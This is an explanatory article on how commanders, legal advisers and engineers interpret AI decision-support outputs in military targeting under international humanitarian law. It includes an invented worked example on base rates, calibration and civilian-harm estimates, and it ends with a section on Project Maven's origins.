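# How commanders and legal advisers interpret AI decision support in military targeting, and who answers for the result

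## Decision-support systems, military targeting and who decides

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data, or to recommend an action, for a human who formally decides. Armed forces use such systems for logistics, maintenance and war-gaming. Their most contentious use is in targeting, the process by which a military chooses which people and objects to attack and how to attack them. The software may pick out a vehicle in drone video, rank a list of suspected fighters, estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, or draft the summary that a commander reads before approving a strike. A person still approves or rejects the strike, but there is dispute about how meaningful that approval is when the person cannot see how the software reached its answer, and about who is accountable if the approval is wrong.

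*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees. A rule-based tool, such as one that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Machine-learning software derives its own rules from examples. It labels an object a missile based on how closely the object resembles things marked "missile" in its training data. Such software can handle problems for which nobody could write out the rules, but similar inputs may give different outputs, and the user may have no way to find out why. Arthur Holland Michel sets out this trade-off in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict.

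### How they differ from autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared autonomous weapons with AI decision-support systems in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They found that autonomous weapons act only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems can be used at almost any stage, from the first search for targets to the damage assessment afterwards. An autonomous weapon carries out a general decision that humans made in advance, such as an order to attack a certain type of radar within a certain area. A decision-support system informs a particular decision that a human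 has yet to make.

An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore focus on limits set before launch and on the means to abort. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun emphasize whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

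The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is less firm in practice. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself. Software that can cue a weapon directly also leaves less opportunity to reconsider than software that prints a list. If an operator approves whatever appears, a decision-support system works almost like an autonomous weapon, even if the operator keeps the formal authority. For this reason, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the standard term but do not assume that the systems support the people who use them.

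### The targeting cycle and who holds authority in it

Militaries organise targeting as a cycle. US and NATO doctrine divide it into six phases; Blanchard and Bruun condense the published versions into four. The phases overlap and repeat. A pre-planned ("deliberate") attack may take weeks to prepare, while a "dynamic" one, against a target that has just appeared, may leave only minutes for preparation.

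**Setting the aims.** Political leaders and senior commanders set the campaign's aims and issue rules of engagement, the orders that govern when their forces may fire. Legal advisers comment on those rules. Blanchard and Bruun regard the use of AI at this level as more an aspiration than a practice, though war-gaming software may shape the aims indirectly.

**Finding and checking targets.** Intelligence analysts search imagery, intercepted communications and reports for candidates, compare the sources and nominate targets. Planners choose a weapon for each target and estimate the civilian harm. The legal adviser examines whether the file supports a lawful attack, and under what conditions. A commander controls the target list and can approve an entry, remove it or send it back for more work. Reported uses of AI are concentrated at this stage. For example, software flags a person whose daily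 movements correlate with those of known suspects, or helps planners choose a munition.

**Carrying out the attack.** Operators find the target again, confirm that it is the right one and watch for civilians. The commander with delegated strike authority gives the order. Holland Michel notes in the ICRC study that in many modern militaries, this commander must seek approval from someone higher up if the estimated harm to civilians exceeds a set threshold. Software may track the target or compare available weapons.

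After an attack, analysts work out whether it achieved its purpose and whether it harmed civilians. A commander then decides whether to attack again and whether to open an investigation.

Engineers have no authority in this sequence, and their influence is easy to miss because most of it comes earlier. They select the training data, define the categories the model can recognise and set the score at which an object appears on the analyst's screen. The analyst cannot nominate or clear an object that never appears there. Blanchard and Bruun similarly note that developers may fix target types long before anyone deploys the system.

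The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) gives legal advisers "an important support role" and sets out what commander and adviser may expect of each other. The commander may overrule the adviser, and the decision remains the commander's even when the adviser agrees with it. States differ over whom the adviser answers to. The ICRC describes one arrangement in which advisers answer only to the commander they serve, and another in which they also answer to the defence ministry's legal department. Under the second, an adviser can take doubts to someone other than the commander.

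### Kinds of output

Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one military AI system often doesn't apply to another, and they discuss software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets. The same caution applies to individual outputs, because a question that exposes a weakness in one may be useless for the next. A commander may see all of the following in one briefing.

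| Output | Example | What the reader needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The label "armoured vehicle" on a drone image | What did the sensor record? What harmless objects look the same from this angle? |
| Ranking | Phone users in order of their resemblance to known fighters | Resemblance in what respect? Is the top name a strong candidate, or only the best of a weak list? |
| Harm estimate | Expected civilian deaths for one bomb at one hour | How old are the population data? Does the model allow for people passing through? |
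| Proposed course of action | Advice to strike with long-range artillery | What goals and limits did planners enter? Did the options include waiting, or not attacking? |
| Written summary | A paragraph condensing forty intelligence reports | Which report supports each sentence? What did the software leave out? |

Many outputs carry a confidence score. The score can be read as a probability of being correct only if the model is calibrated for the conditions in which the force uses it, meaning that 80% of outputs scored at 80% are correct.

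Decision-support output is harder to interpret when one message combines several kinds of information. The ICRC contrasts a plain description, that a vehicle belongs to the class of armoured fighting vehicles, with a message giving 85% confidence that it is a threatening enemy tank and recommending artillery. The longer message contains a detection, a guess about allegiance, a judgement of threat and a plan, but only one number, so a reader cannot tell which of the four the number applies to. Holland Michel worries that such combined outputs reduce a series of human judgements to a single choice of whether to trust the system. When systems are chained, so that one program identifies a threat, a second plans the response and a third picks the weapon, an early error passes through all three, with fewer people along the way to catch it.

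None of these outputs is a legal finding. The label "armoured vehicle", for example, describes an object, but the software does not apply the rules that determine whether that object is a lawful target.

### The rules that govern an attack

The main written rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. These rules are part of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law.

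Distinction is the rule that forces may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse that stored rockets last year may fail this test today, so the age of the underlying data matters legally as well as technically.

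In case of doubt, the Protocol requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian. The attacker must also presume, in case of doubt, that objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not contributing to military action. The treaty does not set a percentage at which doubt ends. A high position on a ranked list cannot supply that threshold, because some entry will rank highest even when the evidence for every entry is weak.

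Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because the test refers to what is "expected" and "anticipated", the commander's decision is judged on what they knew, or reasonably should have known, before the attack. There is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gain. A computed harm estimate can inform one side of the comparison, but an estimate below the approval threshold does not make an attack proportionate, because the threshold only determines who must decide.

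Precautions are the steps an attacker must take whether or not the first two rules seem satisfied. Both those who plan an attack and those who decide on it must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons, timing and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. The ICRC's position is that commanders may use computer analysis in meeting these duties, and have to assess information from all available sources, but that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to be enough.

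Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but only "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level" (quoted in Dinstein 2021, *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*). These lawyers advise on applying the Conventions and the Protocol and on the legal instruction of troops. The wording leaves each state considerable discretion. It does not require a lawyer beside every strike operator, give the lawyer a veto, or address whether the adviser must understand the software behind a recommendation.

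The ICRC counted 169 states bound by the Protocol as of April 2010, and a few more have joined since. The United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it, and Israel has not signed. States outside the Protocol must still follow customary law, which consists of general state practices accepted as legally required. The customary rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions also apply in civil wars. Article 82, which requires legal advisers, covers only conflicts between states. The ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces* identifies a customary counterpart, Rule 141 in the ICRC's list of customary rules, which extends the duty to internal conflicts but places no explicit obligation on armed groups. The United States objects to much of the Protocol, but not to the requirement for legal advisers.

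The ICRC compiled that list and states did not negotiate it, so how far it settles what custom requires is open to argument. *Assessing the authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study* (2022), an analysis of citations by governments, courts and other bodies, found that they increasingly treat it as highly authoritative. Disagreement persists on particular rules, including the presumption of civilian status. Until July 2023, the US Department of Defense denied in its law of war manual that custom contained such a presumption. It revised the manual that month to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

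### Responsibility, accountability and traceability

Responsibility for an attack belongs to the people who planned it, decided on it and carried it out, and to the state they serve. Blanchard and Bruun and the ICRC agree that nobody can transfer it to a machine. What criminal courts or injured states can do to enforce it is a separate question. Accountability means that the people responsible must explain the decision to someone entitled to judge it, and must bear the consequences. Traceability is a property of records and systems that lets an investigator reconstruct which data and software version produced an output, who saw it and what they did next.

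An outside inquiry will struggle unless it has the legal power to read the system's logs and those logs record what the analyst saw. Blanchard and Bruun expect decision support to make traceability particularly difficult, because AI may be used early in the targeting cycle and its influence is then hard to identify from the final strike file. Holland Michel foresees that blame may fall on the last person to use the system, for a failure that this person could not have detected, or be spread over so many developers, data suppliers and officers that each can disclaim it.

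### The case for these systems and the main worry

The military case for decision-support systems starts from the fact that satellites, drones and intercepts produce more material than analysts can read. A headquarters that misses a report may strike the wrong building or lose a real target. Supporters claim gains in speed, quality and consistency. Some experimental evidence supports the claim about speed. Holland Michel cites a test, published in 2003, in which a planning tool cut the time to develop a course of action from 16 hours to 20 minutes, but the time saved does not by itself show whether the plans were better.

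The humanitarian argument for these tools relies on the same capacity. Software that finds the one report mentioning a clinic near the target helps a commander take precautions, and better maps of power and water networks could improve harm estimates. The ICRC accepts that such tools may help people comply with the law and reduce risks to civilians, but it says users must be able to understand and challenge the outputs and must have time to deliberate.

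Critics doubt that those conditions hold in a busy headquarters. They worry mainly about automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when other available evidence should have led the user to reject it. Speed makes the bias more dangerous because it leaves less time to consult that evidence. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) draw on reported Israeli use since October 2023 to argue that tools presented as harmless aids already take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their case study relies on what others have reported about those systems, so it is better evidence of how the tools could plausibly lead to harm than of how often they do.

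Much of the disagreement is about how a headquarters uses the time that decision support saves. Analysts who spend an hour less searching imagery can use it to check a target against a second source, or to watch a building until the family inside leaves. Armies already recognise such delay, which they call "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The headquarters can also use the hour to carry out another strike. Commanders choose between these uses when they set the tempo of operations, and tests of a model's accuracy will not show which they chose.

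## A worked example: one recommendation read by an engineer, a lawyer and a commander

A decision-support system has flagged a three-storey block in a town of 10,000 buildings as an enemy command post. The town, the system, the staff and all the figures about them are invented, and the figures are round enough to check the arithmetic by hand. The example also uses some rules and methods published by real armed forces, with a source for each.

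The file that reaches headquarters contains a satellite image with the block outlined, the label "command post", a confidence score of 95%, an estimate of three civilian deaths and a proposal to attack with one guided bomb. The legal adviser, the commander and an engineer who knows how the software performed in tests all have to interpret it. All three see the 95%, and each may assume that the other two know what it means.

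### How often a flag is right

The enemy uses 100 of the 10,000 buildings for military purposes. That share, 1%, is the base rate. The system flags 90% of the buildings in military use and mistakenly flags 5% of the others.

| | In military use | Not in military use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All buildings | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

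Of the 585 flagged buildings, 90 are in military use, so a flag is right 15.4% of the time. False flags outnumber correct ones because the 5% false-positive rate applies to buildings not in military use, which are 99 times as numerous as those that are.

Someone who hears that the system "finds 90% of military buildings" can easily conclude, wrongly, that 90% of flagged buildings are military. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The system classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 buildings correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in this town, because 99% of the buildings are not in military use.

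A claim of accuracy also needs a comparison. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports on a panel at a summit on military AI in The Hague, where the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska asked what accuracy represents and what militaries are comparing it to. In the invented town, the alternative might be a team of analysts who find 60 of the 100 military buildings and wrongly nominate 1% of the non-military ones. Their list would contain 60 correct nominations and 99 wrong ones, so 38% of it would be right, compared with 15.4% of the system's list. But the analysts would miss 40 military buildings, while the system would miss 10. Which is better depends on what the headquarters does next with the list and how much worse it is to bomb a house than to overlook a command post. The engineer can supply both sets of error rates but has no special authority to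 decide which kind of error is worse.

The 15.4% also depends on where the staff searched. If patrol reports had first narrowed the search to 400 buildings, including all 100 in military use, the same software would produce 90 correct flags and 15 wrong ones, so 86% of its flags would be right. Nobody at headquarters knows the base rate exactly. If the enemy used 300 buildings in the town instead of 100, about 36% of flags would be right. The engineer should therefore give a range and state its assumptions. The figure also describes flagged buildings as a group, so if the staff know more about this particular block, they should use that information.

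### What the 95% on the screen means

The supplier tested the system on 1,000 images, half of them showing military buildings. The system flagged 450 of the 500 military buildings and 25 of the 500 others. About 95% of its flags (450 of 475) were correct, so the supplier set the score for a flag at 95%. The score was calibrated on those images, meaning that it matched the share of flags that were correct. In the town, the system has the same detection and false-alarm rates, but the score is far too high because only 1% of the buildings are military, compared with half in the test.

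An engineer can find this out by sampling. Staff pick 50 flagged buildings at random, establish by other means what each one is, and count how many are in military use. If eight are, the observed rate is 16%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 8% to 29%, but even 29% is far below 95%. Buildings that the force has already attacked are a poor substitute for a random sample, because staff chose them for looking convincing and may not be able to tell from the rubble what a building was used for.

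The detection and false-alarm rates may not carry over from the test either. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025), by an engineer and a lawyer, argues that no dataset can capture every aspect of a battlefield, where terrain, population and civilian movement all vary. In the test region, a generator and a row of parked vehicles might have been good signs of a headquarters. In a town with daily power cuts, bakeries and clinics have generators too. If this doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%, the system flags 990 civilian buildings, and only 8% of its flags are right. The enemy also has reason to deceive the system, and the ICRC warns that deliberate deception can quickly make training data obsolete.

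In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues that any advertised success rate may also be misleading, because some systems keep learning from incoming data, which shifts their error rates. A force can reduce this problem by freezing the software between tests and recording which version produced each output, but conditions in the town will still change. Gregor Pavlin, an industry scientist on the panel in The Hague, said that developers were trying to build in warnings that a system may have become less reliable, and that users had to be ready for such changes.

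### Whether a second check adds anything

The staff ask a drone crew to watch the block for two days, without telling the crew the score. The crew look for guards and couriers. They recognise 90% of real military buildings this way and mistakenly confirm 10% of the others. Across all 585 flagged buildings, they would confirm 81 of the 90 real ones and about 50 of the 495 mistakes. A flagged building that the crew confirm is in military use about 62% of the time.

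Working in odds gives the same answer more quickly. Before any flag, the odds that a building is in military use are 1 to 99. A flag is 18 times as likely on a military building as on any other (90% divided by 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. A positive report from the crew is nine times as likely for a military building (90% divided by 10%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 11, a probability of 62%. A third independent check, as reliable as the crew's, would multiply the odds by nine again and raise the probability to about 94%.

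A negative report should count just as heavily. If the crew see nothing suspicious, the chance that the flagged building is military falls to 2%. The legal adviser therefore needs to hear about every check the staff made, including those that found nothing. If the staff keep asking different teams until one says yes, and that yes is the only answer in the file, it is much weaker evidence than it appears.

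This multiplication assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that once we know what a building is, a mistake in one check does not make a mistake in the other more likely. The software draws partly on a facility database, where a 14-month-old entry lists the block as an enemy headquarters. An analyst who looks up the block in the same database will find the same entry and report that a second source agrees. If the look-up only repeats the basis for the flag, it will confirm all 585 flagged buildings, including the 495 mistakes, and the chance that a flag is correct will stay at 15.4%. A correction also does not help if it is in a database that the targeting staff's software never consults, as the section on the Minab school strike discusses.

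Partial dependence is harder to spot. Say that half of the 495 mistakes come from outdated database entries, and that the second check relies on the same entries but otherwise works as well as the drone crew. The second check then passes all of the database mistakes and a tenth of the others, about 272 in total, along with 81 real military buildings. A building that passes is military 23% of the time, instead of 62%. The two reports may come from different units under different letterheads, so the file can look the same as it would if the checks were independent.

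Sending a human to look does not guarantee an independent check. If the software flagged the block because of the aerials on its roof, and the drone crew also judge by aerials, both may misidentify a radio repair shop. Knowing the software's answer can also influence the person checking it, so the crew in the example did not see the score. A later section covers experiments on how officers respond to such advice. The ICRC recommends designing these systems so that users can cross-check output against another source of information. The engineer's job is to trace both sources back to see whether they rely on the same evidence.

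The law sets no percentage at which doubt ends, so 62% does not settle whether the commander may attack. It means that about three of every eight buildings with a file like this one are not in military use. "In military use" might also cover a command post, a store of uniforms or a canteen, so the legal adviser still has to ask what this block contributes to the enemy's operations today.

### Where the estimate of three deaths comes from

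Armed forces had methods for estimating civilian harm well before the current generation of AI. The US method appears in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, an instruction by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015), the country's most senior military officers. The trade publication Defense Daily describes a later version as classified, so the 2015 text is a guide to the method, but current practice may differ in detail. American instructors still teach the method. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) includes a casualty estimation worksheet and tables of the distances at which weapons cause unintended harm.

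The method consists of five questions. Has the force positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them and still achieve the aim? How many civilians would the attack kill or injure? Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher commander? Analysts answer the physical questions using tables of weapon effects and population density, and observations of when people come and go.

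The third question often has no answer that is good for everyone. A fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside the building reduces the danger from flying fragments. Setting a warhead off in the air protects neighbouring structures from blast but exposes people in the street to more fragments, and a single casualty figure does not show who bears the risk.

Under the instruction, the estimate assumes that the weapon works as designed. It excludes secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target. It also excludes passing cars, pedestrians and other civilians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. Staff should use imagery no more than 90 days old, though the force commander may extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. An image taken 41 days ago meets the limit but would not show a family that moved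 in last week.

### What an average can hide

In the invented case, the planners have compared two times for the attack. At noon, three people are always at work in the shop next door, and the bomb would kill all of them. At night the shop is empty except for a watchman, but on one night in ten, families who have fled shelling elsewhere, 20 people in all, sleep in its basement. The night attack has a 90% chance of killing one civilian and a 10% chance of killing 21. The average number of deaths is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3, the same as at noon, so the software prints "3" for both.

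The night attack would most likely cause one death, fewer than the noon attack, but its worst result is seven times as bad as the noon attack's. A force that carried out ten such night attacks, each with an independent 10% risk of killing 21 civilians, would have a 65% chance of doing so at least once. The average would predict total deaths quite well over many attacks, but the commander has to decide on a single attack.

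The choice of summary can also change who makes the decision. Under the US instruction, an attack is classed as "5-High" when its casualty estimate exceeds the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the rules of engagement set. If the cut-off in the example is five, software that reports the average, three, or the most likely result, one, leaves the decision with the commander. Software that reports the worst case would put the attack above the cut-off. The programmer who chose what to display may not have known that the choice affected the level of approval.

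A commander who sees only the average also can't tell that it would help to have someone watch the basement door in the evening. If observation reliably shows whether the families are there, the force can attack only when they are absent. This lowers the expected toll from three deaths to one, and the force has to wait on one night in ten. Watching the shop at noon would not lower the toll in this way, because the workers are always there. If the engineer reports both possible evening outcomes and explains that they depend on whether the families are there, the commander can decide to have the door watched.

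The estimate of three civilian deaths also depends on the block being a command post. It excludes the eight people who sleep there because they are assumed to be enemy personnel. At 62% confidence, there is a 38% chance that the block is not in military use, in which case those eight are probably civilians. Adding 38% of eight to the original three gives an average of about six civilian deaths. Pavlin asked the panel how an error in one component might cascade through a system and whether the user could catch it, and that question applies here.

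Klonowska asked the panel whether false positives are the same as collateral damage. The commander should keep them separate. Proportionality concerns incidental harm from an attack on a military objective. Bombing the wrong building is a failure to identify the target, and a valuable target elsewhere does not offset it. The combined figure of six deaths helps show how much depends on identifying the target correctly, but the legal adviser shouldn't weigh it against military advantage as if all six were incidental.

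### Why "excessive" cannot be read off a number

Whether three expected deaths are excessive depends on what the attack achieves. If the block houses the staff directing an assault that is under way, destroying it might save a besieged unit. If it is a reserve post that the enemy has not used for a month, the gain is slight. The casualty estimate is the same in both cases. The treaty refers to an attack which "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, but does not specify whether to use an average, the most likely outcome or the worst case.

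A supplier could not close this gap by adding the line "proportionate, 88%" to the screen. The software would have learned from earlier attacks that somebody had labelled proportionate or excessive, and the 88% would measure how closely the new attack resembled them. But an earlier commander's approval does not prove that the earlier attack was lawful. Resemblance is also the wrong test, because the law requires each attack to be judged in its own circumstances, and the decisive one may never have appeared in the training data. More data would not solve this, because reasonable commanders can disagree about the same facts. They are expected to draw on their operational experience and to take seriously what it means to kill people, and a statistical match cannot replace either.

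Participants in the session that Woodcock recorded described similar limits on the role of software. Neil Davison of the ICRC said that software supplies only a technical proxy in support of a legal judgement. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on how people and machines work together, thought a system could calculate safety or mission effectiveness but should leave the trade-off between values to people.

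A tool that only supplies information can still affect the legal reasoning. Drawing on Woodcock's research, Dorsey argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that such tools change how commanders think even when commanders still make the final decision. She sees AI as the latest step in a longer move towards relying on numbers in warfare, and the casualty cut-off as an earlier one. The cut-off expresses acceptable civilian harm as a number, and staff can then assume that a strike within the commander's authority is also proportionate.

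Dorsey also expects the first estimate to act as an anchor, a starting value that pulls later judgements towards it. In the example, the commander reads "3" and then hears that families have entered the basement. The estimate should now rise to 21, but an anchored commander might raise it only to five or six. She also worries about cognitive offloading, where people hand mental work to a tool and assume that it has considered everything relevant. Over time, she argues, commanders who keep following recommendations may lose the skill of making the assessment themselves. These effects are plausible, and she cites research on several of them, so there is good reason to test for them. But her paper does not measure how commanders judge proportionality with and without such software, so it does not estimate how large the effects are.

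Dorsey accepts that the same tools can sometimes help prevent violations and protect civilians. Defenders of estimation go further and say that commanders can use numbers to discipline their intuition. A commander without an estimate still has a figure in mind, but it is vaguer and nobody else can question it. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), calls the estimate a "decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework", and expects a rigorous method to help the decision-maker weigh the risk against the military advantage.

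Sarah Holewinski, director of the Washington office of Human Rights Watch and previously an adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the cut-off, telling Defense Daily that such a value acted as a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable civilian casualties. Another argument in Defense Daily is that people can correct estimates. If a force compares its predictions with what happened and finds that it systematically underestimates civilian deaths, it can recalibrate the method, which is much harder to do with a commander's unrecorded impression.

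This reply is persuasive for estimates, but much less so for software that gives a verdict. Investigating the site can show that an estimate of three deaths was wrong and help improve the next one, but no later observation can show that an attack was "88% proportionate". Holewinski and Dorsey are largely describing different effects of the same cut-off, which starts a discussion about attacks above it and may end discussion about attacks below it. A headquarters could keep the first effect and limit the second by requiring written reasons in both cases. It could also ask commanders, before they see the estimate, to record how much harm they would consider excessive, though whether this would reduce anchoring needs to be tested.

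The US instruction separates estimation from the legal test. An appendix on cyber and other non-kinetic operations describes the need for an estimate as "separate and distinct from proportionality analysis". The chiefs also state that the method neither adds to nor reduces a commander's legal obligations. They caution against using it as the sole justification for delaying an attack on a lawful target, so neither a high nor a low estimate decides the matter by itself.

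### Six minutes per file

So far, the example has put no time limit on the three readers. In practice, the block is one of 600 recommendations that arrive during a 12-hour shift, and the headquarters has five legal advisers. Together they have 5 × 12 × 60 = 3,600 minutes, or six minutes per recommendation, if only one adviser reads each one and all five work without breaks or interruptions.

A reviewer with six minutes might spend two on the dates and sources, one on the list of protected sites, two on the harm estimate and one on a question to the analyst. That would leave no time to discover that the database look-up and the software rely on the same old entry. If a tenth of the files need half an hour each, those 60 take 1,800 minutes, which leaves three minutes and twenty seconds for each of the other 540.

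If every recommendation had to pass an independent check like the drone crew's before reaching a lawyer, about 134 of the 600 would remain, and each would get 27 minutes instead of six. But the check would discard one in ten of the real military buildings, and 600 checks at two days of drone time each would not be feasible. A quicker check, or a higher score for admission to the list, would be more realistic. Alternatively, the commander can cap the list at the number of recommendations the staff can examine, so that they are no longer limited to six minutes for each.

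Davison asked the panel whether international humanitarian law in effect sets a speed limit. The ICRC asks for enough time to deliberate but does not say how much, and a universal minimum would make little sense, because an isolated radar that observers have watched for a week may need less time than an occupied block of flats. A headquarters can still work out its own minimum by timing how long trained advisers take to find errors planted in practice files. If they find most of the errors in twenty minutes but few in six, six minutes is too short for that kind of file.

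Volume matters even when the error rate is low, so an error rate should be reported with the number of decisions. If the staff reduced mistakes to 1% and approved all 600 recommendations, they would still approve six wrong buildings in a shift. Viveros Álvarez makes the same argument without a calculation, warning that a small margin of error would endanger thousands of civilians when software proposes targets at an unprecedented rate.

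### What the engineer, the lawyer and the commander owe one another

The engineer has to translate the score into a statement about this town. "95% confidence" becomes "of every thirteen buildings that the software flags here, about two are in military use, and after the drone crew's report the figure is about five in eight". The engineer should also state the test conditions, the software version, how recent the inputs are and which of them the second check also used, and should define the label, because engineers and lawyers may use "military" differently. Van Diggelen told the panel that an explanation can contain more than the user has time to consider, so the engineer has to be brief. The section on language models in military staffs covers the further problems with explanations that software writes for itself.

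Much of this work has to happen before the file exists. Assaad and Dorsey want designers to build in auditability and explainability from the start, because an engineer who joins the discussion later cannot recover a source that the system never logged. If the headquarters has no engineer on duty, the file itself has to include the local error rates, in words the lawyer and commander can understand.

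The legal adviser's most useful questions are those that could change the advice. What does the block do for the enemy now, and how do we know? What else could explain the couriers? Do the sources have a common origin? Did any check come back negative? Who might be inside or next door, and at what hour? What would we learn by waiting a day? An adviser who asks only whether the score is high enough is considering the problem only in the software's terms. The adviser doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics, but does need to recognise when an answer is about the test images rather than the town.

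The engineer may also ask the lawyer which features matter legally in software meant to distinguish command posts from police stations, and which outcomes in a range of possible death tolls would affect the advice. Klonowska warned the panel that designers will end up having to deal with such questions if others leave them unanswered. A setting that looks purely technical, such as the minimum score a building needs to appear on the screen, then involves a legal judgement that no lawyer has made.

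The commander has to be able to give reasons that do not depend on the machine's authority. To justify an approval, the commander would explain what the block contributes to enemy operations, which separate sources support that belief, what the attack would achieve, what harm is expected and how bad it could be, why that harm is not excessive, and why a different weapon or a delay would not do. The commander would also specify what should stop the attack at the last moment, such as people entering the basement. One test is to cross out the 95% and reread the reasons. If they no longer support the attack, the commander has relied on a score calibrated for a different place.

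The commander doesn't approve the attack. The front is quiet, the drone is available for two more nights, and a 38% chance of hitting the wrong building seems too high when more information is available. One analyst thinks the couriers may be customers of a money-transfer office on the ground floor. The commander sends the file back for a third source that doesn't rely on the database or on watching visitors, and orders observation of the basement entrance. If an assault had been under way and there had been no time to wait, the decision would have been harder, because the attack would have offered a greater advantage and delay would have been more dangerous, even though the error rates would have been the same.

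### A one-page decision record

Whoever examines the decision later needs to know what the commander knew at the time, so the staff should complete the record before any attack and keep the original if they correct it. They should also record rejected and postponed recommendations, because otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether the headquarters ever turned any down.

No source named here prescribes this form, but parts of it follow published rules or recommendations. The last column shows which parts do and which were invented for this example.

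| Element | Entry for the invented block | Published basis or illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Target and claimed use | Three-storey block; brigade command post | Positive identification is the first of the five questions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. |
| Provenance | Software version 3.2; satellite image, phone data, facility database | Assaad and Dorsey call for auditability. The list of fields is illustrative. |
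| Dates | Image 41 days old; database entry 14 months; population table three years | The Joint Chiefs of Staff limit the age of imagery to 90 days, or 180 with a waiver. Recording the other dates is illustrative. |
| Known error rates | In tests: 90% detection, 5% false alarms. In this town: about 15% of flags right. Score not calibrated here | The ICRC wants users to account for a system's limits in the circumstances of use. The figures and format are illustrative. |
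| Independent checks | Drone crew, unaware of the score: positive. Database look-up: same origin as the flag, so not counted. Combined estimate: 62% | The ICRC recommends cross-checking with another source. Tracing a common origin and logging negative results are illustrative. |
| Civilian harm | Noon: three deaths. Night: 90% chance of one, 10% chance of 21. Passers-by and secondary explosions not included | The Joint Chiefs of Staff list these exclusions. Showing the separate outcomes is illustrative. |
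| Legal advice and time spent | Doubt remains about current use; further verification is feasible. 25 minutes | The ICRC asks for sufficient time to deliberate. Recording the minutes is illustrative. |
| Dissent | Analyst: couriers may be customers of a money-transfer office. Not resolved | Illustrative. |
| Decision and reasons | Not approved. Obtain a third source and watch the basement for two nights, because the front is quiet and delay costs little. Commander's name and time of decision | Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders remain responsible for verification and proportionality. The written format is illustrative. |

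## Project Maven in Somalia and Syria

Project Maven is the US military's programme for using AI to find possible targets in sensor data. US forces have used it in war zones since December 2017, but almost no information like that in the invented headquarters' decision record is public. A record like that would let a reviewer find out which software version flagged a building and who checked the flag.

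### From drone video to a targeting map

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up the Maven team in 2017 and put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). The team first applied computer vision, software that labels objects in images, to drone video. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more than analysts could watch, and some of the footage went unreviewed. For comparison, the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

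Google was an early partner but left in 2018, after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter. The data company Palantir became the main contractor, while Microsoft, Amazon and others supplied algorithms. The early algorithms were crude. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that the programme wanted software that could tell men, women and children apart. But an object in drone video may be only three pixels across, so Microsoft settled for two labels, "people" and "vehicles". Manson stressed that the algorithms have improved since.

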